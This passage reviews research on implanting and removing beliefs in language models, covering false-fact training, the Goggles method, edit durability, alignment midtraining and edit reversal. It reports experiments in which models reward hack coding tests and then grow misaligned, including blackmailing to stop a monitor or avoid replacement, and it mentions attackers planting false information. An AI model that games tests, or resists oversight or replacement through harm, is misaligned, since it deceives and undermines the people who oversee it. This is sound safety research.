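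One possible explanation is that thousands of confident documents about something nonexistent teach a model to treat unfamiliar names as real. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on documents about real but obscure things, so we can't separate the effect of falsehood from that of confident writing.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* found a related loss with plain statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, training on false facts shrank the gap between the average readings for true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

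### Teaching a text as fiction

A developer may want a model to know what a text claims without believing it. For example, the model might need to recognise a conspiracy theory. Slocum and colleagues found that labelling training documents as false doesn't reliably achieve this. Mayne and colleagues studied this failure in 2026 and called it Negation Neglect. In one of their examples, models trained on documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres came to believe he had won, despite strong warnings before and after the text.

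Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tried to get models to recognise fictional claims as fiction by changing the training procedure rather than the text. Models trained on documents labelled as fictional recognised the claims as fiction only about 9% of the time. Models trained with Penman's method, Goggles, on documents without labels did so about 91% of the time.

Goggles works with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. For an input $x$, the output is

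$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Ordinary training computes a gradient for $A$ and $B$ from the text and uses it to adjust them. Goggles is a set of small networks that adds a correction to each gradient before this adjustment. Penman trained these networks in four steps.

1. Qwen3-8B reads a document, along with a prompt saying that it is fictional, and answers questions about it. These answers serve as the teacher.
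2. A new LoRA trains on the document without that prompt, while Goggles corrects the gradients.
3. A loss function compares the resulting model with the teacher on questions about the document, and with the original model on unrelated questions.
4. An optimiser adjusts Goggles to reduce the loss.

If $\psi$ stands for the settings of Goggles and $\phi_s$ for the LoRA's weights at a sampled stage $s$ of its training, the loss is

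$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{unrelated}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first term is small when the model treats the document as fiction, and the second when its other answers stay the same. Penman used documents about roughly 4,000 subjects, and training took about 12 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. After that, the same Goggles could process documents about new subjects without a teacher.

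The table shows how often models treated the content as false. A second version of Goggles taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. Distillation instead trains the model directly to imitate the teacher while it learns the documents.

| Training | Sheeran | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
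| Plain documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as fiction | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, fiction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, planted test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

The two rows for Goggles average 88% and 95%, so the headline figure of about 91% probably combines them. Distillation did at least as well in the cases Penman tested, though the paper elsewhere gives 90% for the Sheeran case. Goggles can be reused, an advantage over distillation, which needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject.

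The method did little damage elsewhere. Scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error, and the fiction version hardly affected the model's answers about real facts related to each invented claim. In the Sheeran and dentist experiments, the effect lasted through 656 training steps. However, Goggles was active on the planted documents throughout, so these runs show only that more of the same text didn't eliminate the effect. Continuing to train on the claim with Goggles off would be a harder test.

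Penman tried the method only with LoRA on one 8-billion-parameter model. Each new stance or model needs its own Goggles, and the effect disappears if the later training uses a lower learning rate than Goggles was trained with. The teacher's prompt defines the stance, so the method might in principle produce graded confidence by having the teacher treat a claim as probable but uncertain. Both versions that Penman tested treat the content as false.

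### Direct edits under later training

Developers often continue to train a model after editing it, for reasons unrelated to the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how this further training affects direct weight edits. They made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on common-sense questions. The edits' success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% when they used LoRA and to 24.4% when they trained all the weights. The result depended heavily on the model, and in GPT-J the success rate was still 99.0% after they trained all the weights.

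AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because of how AlphaEdit protects old facts. It writes new facts in little-used directions, which later training can overwrite without making the model worse at the new task. If they are right, containing the edits this way also makes them less durable.

Facts from pre-training survive further training better than edited facts do. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put edited versions of GPT-2 XL through four kinds of further training. The models still recalled about 80% of a sample of facts from pre-training, but generally a smaller share of the edited facts. When the researchers trained only the last eight of the 48 layers, the edited facts lasted as well as those from pre-training.

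That seems to conflict with another result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer. The position of the trained layers may explain the difference. Training layers before the edited ones can change the key so that the edit no longer matches it, whereas training only later layers does not change the key.

### Does an implanted belief guide later learning?

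A belief should also affect what a model concludes from new experience. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack in reinforcement learning can develop emergent misalignment, as can models trained on bad medical advice. Earlier researchers had found that a training prompt calling reward hacking acceptable largely prevents this misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could implant the same idea before the reinforcement learning began.

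Researchers generated about 56,000 documents (around 200 million tokens) and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests.

The documents worked by the usual standards. When asked directly, the model expressed the belief far more often than the original model did, and it used the belief in related tasks. It also kept to the belief more often under hostile prompts and in debates, and judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably.

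The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems whose test cases were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran or copying the expected answers into the code. To measure misalignment, they averaged ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from tests of whether the model would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

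Cheating models that had seen no synthetic documents had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Those that had learned from the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, and their average was higher on all ten measures. If the documents made no difference, the chance that all four runs would score above the other five is 1 in 126. When the researchers instead put the message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, misalignment stayed about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

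Jose and Stastny checked two other explanations for the difference between the groups. Training on the documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement learning, almost entirely in the monitoring scenario, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario. Models trained on the documents also learned to cheat sooner, but both groups ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, and misalignment stopped rising once they reached that rate.

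A second experiment showed that training on documents can change what a model learns later. About 19,000 new documents claimed that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism. After training on the documents and then the same reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often when answering a set of moral questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

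Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override an old one. The experiment that worked used fewer documents than the one that failed, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. But both used very little text compared with pre-training, which uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and presumably teaches models to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that models resist further training and return to tendencies from pre-training.

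The strength of the old association could explain why the documents failed to help, but not why they made things worse. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. One sample begins with a well-known AI agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points. It describes how this felt like a warning, then presents such behaviour as useful. As in Negation Neglect, the model may have learned the connection with danger more readily than the reassurance.

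The experiment used one model, one set of coding problems and LoRA. The distinction between new and old associations is also a simplification, since the documents that failed were meant to create a new link between reward hacking and helpfulness. Still, the result shows a gap in the usual measures of belief depth, which test what a model says and does now and in this case did not predict how the model would generalise from later training.

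### When later training points the same way

Model spec midtraining, in which a model learns about its specification before alignment training, has produced much better results. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a taste for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to support for America. Both copies were then trained on identical examples of the preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

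They also tested the method on safety scenarios like the blackmail test described earlier, in which an AI email agent could avoid being replaced by causing harm, such as by leaking company secrets. Midtraining followed by alignment fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without midtraining, reduced it to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B. With enough fine-tuning data, however, Qwen3-32B did as well without midtraining as with it.

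The content of the documents affected how often Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm. It did so in 20% of cases when the documents only stated the rules, 12% when they added detailed sub-rules and 2% when they explained the reasons behind the rules.

These results don't contradict "Shallow Beliefs". The cheese examples fitted several explanations, and the documents only had to make one of them more natural. In the safety experiment, the later training demonstrated the behaviour the documents described, and neither stage alone came close to the combined result. By contrast, Jose and Stastny's documents had to stop a model from drawing a conclusion that its pre-training already favoured.

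OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) fits this explanation. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behaved well, and another copy on documents in which they behaved badly. Both copies then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. The documents still had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. But the two models behaved similarly on most tests in ordinary conversation, and on average they did not differ significantly on tests of AI agents. The later training may not be the only reason these results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose documents explained a specification rather than telling stories about AI behaviour.

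Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports mostly positive results with Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable model. Midtraining improved results on most of the safety tests, often adding to the gains from chat training. But the researchers spent many weeks without success, and early versions could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

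### Undoing an edit

A developer who kept a copy of the original weights can easily undo an edit. With LoRA, the developer can also remove $BA$ to return to $W_0$, unless someone has merged the two or trained the model further. Undoing an edit is much harder for someone who has only the edited model, for example after an attacker has inserted false information.

Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning just the edited layers removes edits effectively, with only a modest loss in performance on the new task. But making an edit fail doesn't necessarily restore the old answer.

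Youssef and colleagues used a more direct method in 2026. They split an edited weight matrix into simple components by singular value decomposition and deleted the largest ones, where the edits tend to be concentrated. A small example shows why this works and what it costs. Suppose an edit adds 4 to the first entry of a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

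The edited matrix has components of size 5 and 1. Deleting the larger component removes the edit, but also the original 1 that was part of that component. If several edits share the large components, deleting those components removes all of the edits.

In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only chosen edits. Their method multiplies each entry in the vectors of the largest components by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales the vectors to their original length. An optimiser picks the numbers so that the model answers questions about the chosen facts much as it would with those components deleted. A penalty discourages changes at words other than the end of the subject's name.

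The method requires knowledge of which facts to reverse, but not of the other edits. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, the model's output on the other edited facts matched that of the edited model 74% of the time after the reversal, compared with 21% after deleting the components entirely. A baseline that re-edited the chosen facts did better on this measure, at 85%. Jiang and colleagues found they could separate edits this way when a model contained a moderate number of them.
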